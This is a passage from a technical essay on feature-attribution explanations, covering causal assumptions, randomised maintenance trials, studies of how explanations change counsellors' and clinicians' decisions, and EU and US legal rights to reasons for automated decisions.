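Sarpong and Commey observe that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. For the inspections, the analyst could draw those assumptions as a small causal graph, with arrows from wear to inspection, from wear to failure and from inspection to failure. Given this graph, the analyst should compare pumps with equal wear, and that comparison shows that inspections help. The conclusion depends on the claim that no arrow is missing. If crews also inspect pumps in dusty buildings more often, and dust causes failures, the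 analyst has to account for dust too.

Adjusting for a rough measurement of the common cause may not remove all of the bias. Suppose a sensor classifies pumps as worn or sound and is right 95% of the time, whether or not a crew has inspected the pump. Among pumps classified as worn, 29.3% of the inspected ones fail, compared with 28.1% of the uninspected ones. Among those classified as sound, the rates are 5.6% and 5.1%. Inspections still look slightly harmful in both groups because the sensor misclassifies some pumps, which leaves a larger share of worn pumps among the inspected ones.

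When nobody can draw the graph, assumptions about the general form of the data can sometimes replace it. Flaxman and colleagues trained their model, FADO, on simulated tables with known effects to estimate the effect of every input in a new table. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98 in the eight settings described above, far better than Shapley values did. However, the test systems came from the same families of simulations as the training data. When the researchers added a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a real marketing experiment, FADO gave the copy a large effect, although changing the copy, like changing an early symptom, can't change the outcome.

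FADO's estimates also had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects in 124 real randomised trials. This is a weaker test than it seems, because random assignment removes confounding, so simply comparing the two groups already gives the effect. The result doesn't show that FADO would correctly estimate the effect of inspections.

An experiment avoids the need to know every common cause. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* describes the ideal as assigning different levels of maintenance at random to similar machines and comparing the outcomes. If the company inspected a random 500 of its 1,000 pumps, it could expect about 42 failures among them and 70 among the rest. Because the inspected pumps are chosen at random, wear, dust and any causes nobody thought of would be about equally common in both groups.

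Such a trial would leave some rough-running pumps uninspected, which a plant manager may refuse to allow. She could instead keep all the current inspections and add new ones for a random half of the 760 pumps that crews don't currently inspect. She would expect 17 failures among the 380 newly inspected pumps and 28 among the other 380. With numbers this small, she might have to repeat the trial before she could rule out chance.

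## What decision makers do with these explanations

The manager who stops useful inspections is hypothetical, but explanations have also made real decisions worse in experiments. The clearest field evidence comes from job centres.

### Job counsellors and college degrees

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. From October 2019 to June 2020, the counsellors used a model that estimates whether newly registered people will stay unemployed for a year or more. The model, XGBoost, is not a sequence model. Every counsellor saw its risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. At three of the six job centres, assigned at random, counsellors also saw six features with large Shapley values. For a high rating, these were the six features that raised the risk score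 most. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it, and the researchers later compared the final ratings with each person's actual outcome.

The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the centres without explanations. Counsellors there tended to lower the rating for people with a college degree, whereas the model tended to rate graduates as higher risk. An explanation that listed a degree among the reasons for a high rating therefore conflicted with what the counsellors, as a group, seemed to believe.

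The main analysis covers 5,728 high-risk predictions and adjusts for the risk score and the quarter of the year. Counsellors with explanations were less accurate than those without, by 3.5 percentage points when the list did not include the degree and by 13.9 points when it did. The difference of 10.4 points is the study's main result.

Because this result is a difference between two gaps, it cancels out any constant difference in accuracy between the centres. It could still reflect a difference in how the centres judge graduates, which could arise by chance with only six centres. The pandemic also began during the trial, so graduates who would normally have found work may have stayed unemployed. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the trial, and accept that counsellors' beliefs could improve decisions elsewhere if those beliefs contain information the model lacks.

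Most of the loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. This loss is harder to interpret because an explanation can change which cases a counsellor overrides, so the overridden cases in the two groups may have differed from the start.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests why the conflict matters. SHAP explains the algorithm, but people can easily mistake its output for an account of the real world. A counsellor who reads "college degree" as "degrees keep people out of work" has good reason to reject it. But the list means only that the degree raised this model's score, which can be true even if degrees help people find jobs. The researchers did not ask counsellors how they understood the list, so the causal misreading is a likely but unobserved explanation of the result.

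The earlier paper also reports that counsellors became more confident when the displayed features matched causes they already believed in. That confidence is unwarranted, because such a match is not evidence that the prediction is right.

### Feeling able to change the outcome

A person refused a loan usually wants to know what to change. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation. A second received the points a simple model gave each of six features. A third received the Shapley values of a small neural network, and a fourth was told what loan amount or duration would have reversed the network's decision.

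Participants first rated from 1 to 7 whether they had the means to change their request and get the loan. They then answered two questions on each of several topics and received one point for each correct answer.

| Measure | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the outcome (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
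| Knew what to change (0 to 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knew whether their details helped or hurt (0 to 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could predict other decisions (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to change the outcome, but their answers about what to change hardly improved, and the difference between 0.49 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance. John-Mathews explains that an applicant who sees which features mattered still does not know how changing those features would affect the decision. For example, if the 26-month duration counted heavily against the loan, the attribution does not show whether 20 months would have been short enough.

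The Shapley group did best at judging whether their own details had helped or hurt, which is what an attribution shows. The fourth group learned what to change but became worse at predicting other decisions, perhaps because their explanation drew attention to only two features. Each type of explanation therefore helped with some questions but not others, although two questions per topic are a rough measure.

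One of the correct answers also shows that what raises a model's score can be far from sensible financial advice. To improve their chances, applicants had to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000, even though a larger loan would not have been easier to repay.

### Trust and preference

In *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023), university educators did little better than chance at avoiding a false explanation. The explanations were for bidirectional LSTMs that predict from weekly online activity whether a student will pass a course. In the main interviews, 21 educators each considered two courses and chose the explanation they trusted most from three unlabelled ones. Two came from LIME and SHAP, and the researchers had corrupted the third by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of educators.

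| Course | Chose LIME | Chose SHAP | Chose the corrupted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The 21 educators picked the corrupted explanation in 12 of 42 choices, compared with 14 expected from random picking. Only three chose the same method for both courses. Swamy, Du and colleagues suggest that educators trusted whatever matched their earlier beliefs. The support for this is weak, since the features educators named beforehand agreed with their chosen explanation in only about a quarter of cases.

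Even so, 18 of the 21 teachers could think of at least one improvement to a course after seeing the explanations. The study did not test any of these changes, so it does not show whether they would help students.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations of an LSTM, a sequence model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained it on 284,302 admissions and asked 39 nurses and physicians to judge explanations for five high-risk cases. An attribution, computed with Integrated Gradients, marked influential readings and times. A counterfactual replaced some of the patient's signals until the predicted risk fell below a threshold. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the predicted risk high. Clinicians rated their agreement with statements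 about each explanation from −2 to +2.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average changes to the list of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on all three measures, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main type of explanation in clinical systems. But the first two rows are the clinicians' own reports. All five patients were at high risk, so the study could not show whether an explanation helps a clinician dismiss a false alarm. The evidence supports a preference for attributions, but not the paper's claim that explanations can improve decisions by highlighting important features.

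The last row is based on lists clinicians made of the five features they thought best indicated that the patient was in danger. They made the lists before seeing an explanation and could revise them afterwards. Attributions led to the most revisions. The clinicians were therefore changing their view of the patient after reading an explanation of the model. That may be reasonable if the model is accurate, but nobody checked whether the revised lists were better.

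In the same survey, 30 of the 39 clinicians preferred to see only the few most important features. A short list is easier to read on a busy ward, but it leaves out features that were nearly as important as those shown.

Both of these studies explained sequence models, but neither measured decision quality. The experiments that did measure it mostly explained other kinds of model.

### Advice that doctors should reject

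Supporters of explanations often hope that a doctor who sees the reasons for bad advice will notice that it is bad. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Some cases included a dose recommended by an AI system, and some of those also included a chart of the features behind the recommendation.

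On average, AI advice without an explanation moved the fluid dose by 90 ml per hour from what doctors without advice prescribed, and advice with an explanation moved it by 85 ml per hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the two shifts were the same. There is no agreed correct dose for such patients, so these numbers measure how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it improved their prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some doctors said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, but the study could not show whether the explanation or the model was at fault.

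In a follow-up study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. A screen showed a safe or unsafe recommendation with four explanations. The researchers invented the advice and the explanations, so the experiment tests how doctors respond to explanations, not whether the explanations match a model.

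Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Doctors fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they used the explanations to find out what. Fixation counts are also an imperfect measure, since a doctor can recognise a bad explanation at a glance.

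A larger experiment did measure accuracy. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, not attributions to earlier events. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia.

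Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and still lowered it by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps may have helped slightly in both cases, but the difference for biased models was compatible with no effect.

### Better doses and more agreeable explanations

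Clinicians chose better insulin doses with explained AI advice than without AI in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The system recommends the next dose from recent glucose readings and insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases on their own, then with the recommended dose, and then with both the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Doses counted as better if they were closer, on average, to those chosen by a panel of three specialists.

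| Condition | Error in insulin units | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the part that came from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not. Every clinician went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may also account for some of that last improvement. The four clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly. The four more experienced clinicians became more confident but hardly more accurate.

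He and colleagues then used ten cases to test false explanations, made by shuffling features and contributions. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. Their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so this result does not show how much of the harm came from worse doses. It does suggest that these clinicians paid attention to the explanations' content, whereas the intensive-care doctors gave little sign of doing so.

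The correct explanations in this study have a problem of their own. He and colleagues fit a formula as KernelSHAP does, but add penalties for disagreeing with medical knowledge:

loss = mismatch with the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule k

The constants λₖ set the weight of each rule. In one case, the original explanation showed a combination of past glucose and insulin lowering the recommended dose. Specialists considered this wrong, and adding rules made the contribution positive in the explanation. But if the combination did lower the model's output, adding the rules made a faithful explanation false.

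Specialists accepted the feature, direction and size of 52.5% of items without the rules and 74.3% with them. These percentages measure how plausible the explanations are to specialists. A hospital checking whether the dosing model has learned something medically wrong would do better with the explanation without the rules. The version with the rules may be more useful for teaching a junior clinician how to choose a dose, provided nobody presents it as the model's reasoning.

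The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

### Comparing an explanation with a placebo

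Seeing any chart may change people's decisions, so a fair test of explanations needs a chart that contains no information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a bar chart of random attributions as this placebo in an experiment with 796 online participants. Each participant compared explanations of two models that predict the price of holiday rentals in New York, one trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate.

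| Percentage of correct choices | Random attributions | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 19 numerical features | 49.5 | 52.6 |
| The same data with eight more features, most of them categories | 60.2 | 69.5 |

SHAP improved on the placebo by 9.3 percentage points in the second row and by only 3.1 in the first. Without the placebo, the second row's 69.5% could only be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which would make SHAP's benefit look about twice as large. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants given the placebo's random charts chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was right in six of the ten comparisons in the second row and five in the first.

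The benefit also depended on the type of explanation. In the second row, participants who saw the coefficients of a ridge regression, a simple linear model, were right 46.7% of the time, less often than those who saw random charts. This is good evidence that an explanation can be worse than none for a particular task, though this task is more like a developer choosing between two models than an engineer deciding what to do about a pump.

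### What the law requires

Some people have a legal right to reasons for decisions about them, and the laws differ in what those reasons must describe. None of the rules below requires a decision maker to show what would cause a person to default on a loan or fail a course.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be.

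The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must give the real reasons for the model's output, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not be enough. The court's suggestion about changed data resembles the fourth explanation in the French experiment, which helped applicants see what they could change but not how the system would treat other cases.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in credit, education and recruitment. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation must cover more than an attribution does. For example, if a job counsellor overrides a rating, the counsellor's reasons are part of the decision, and a list of Shapley values would leave them out.

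Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties to document these systems, log their operation and provide information to users. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Mahale points out that until then, a person can ask for an explanation, but the provider has no duty under the Act to keep the records that could confirm it. The legislators justified the delay by citing late standards and late appointments of national authorities.

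The delay also covers the section of the Act that defines high-risk systems, and Article 86 applies only to those systems. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right before December 2027, although Mahale treats it as already in force.

For decisions by AI agents, Mahale adds that a provider should state which question its attribution answers, because the two replay methods compared earlier can identify different steps and the required records would not show which method the provider used.

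In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So when a lender uses a model, the reasons must describe the factors the model used, whether or not those factors cause default.

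The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the status of those circulars.

The commentary also shows how a reference input can enter a legal document. It accepts several ways to select the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can give different answers:

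| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income (10 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but in years in the job (7 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate and legally acceptable, but an applicant who is told only one, without the comparison group, may misjudge what to change.

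### A form for reporting an explanation

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes 14 items to report about explanations in clinical systems. They include an explanation's purpose, limitations, consistency and ability to capture causes. The suggested way to measure uncertainty is to train the model several times from different random seeds, which would reveal low agreement between seeds.

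Several other items have clinicians rate whether an explanation is relevant, coherent and useful for action, which measures its plausibility rather than whether it shows what the model uses. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend showing clinicians only highly relevant features that they can act on. For example, they would leave out a patient's length of stay, or show it only as optional context, because no treatment can change it. If the model relies on length of stay, a clinician who does not see it will misunderstand what the prediction is based on.

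A shorter form can accompany a single explanation. The entries below are invented for the pump example, in the version where the model's output does depend on the temperature at hour 12.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Integrated Gradients on the risk score. The temperature at hour 12 has the largest attribution. |
| Reference input | The average of each signal over pumps in normal operation. |
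| Deletion result against random | Replacing this reading with values that fit the neighbouring hours lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.25. Replacing one reading at random, 100 times, lowers it by 0.02 on average and by 0.09 at most. |
| Seed agreement | The same reading ranks first in 6 of 10 models that differ only in their random starting point. |
| Not tested | We have not tested whether the model responds to the rise or to the level of 66 °C, whether the sensor was working, or whether heat damaged the pump. |

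The deletion test deliberately uses a different replacement from the attribution method. The random deletions show that a fall of 0.45 is unusual for this pump. The engineer can see from the seed result that four of the ten models would have ranked another reading first, though all ten were trained on the same data. For an agent run, "reference input" would be the action that replaced the original step, and the form would also need to state whether the developer reran the agent or only read the log.

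The last entry matters most for the engineer, since she cannot guess what the developers left out. It has to name the specific conclusions she might be tempted to draw, because a sentence such as "this explanation may have limitations" would not help her.

With these results, the developers can rewrite the phrase on her display. "Failure is likely because of the temperature rise" is a claim about the pump, and none of the tests on the form supports it. The supported claim is about the model:

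"The model estimates a 70% risk of failure within a day. Replacing the temperature reading from 18 hours ago with a typical value for the surrounding hours lowers this estimate to 25%. We have not tested whether the temperature affected the pump."

The new text no longer contains the word "rise". To justify restoring it, the developers could raise the temperatures before hour 12 to 66 °C as well, which removes the jump but keeps the 66 °C level. If the predicted risk falls and the altered record still resembles real ones, the model probably responds to the change in temperature.

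None of the experiments described here compared this kind of wording with the usual short phrase. A plant could compare them by giving each version to half of its engineers, along with cases whose causes are known, and counting how often each group cools a bearing when the fault is a loose sensor lead.
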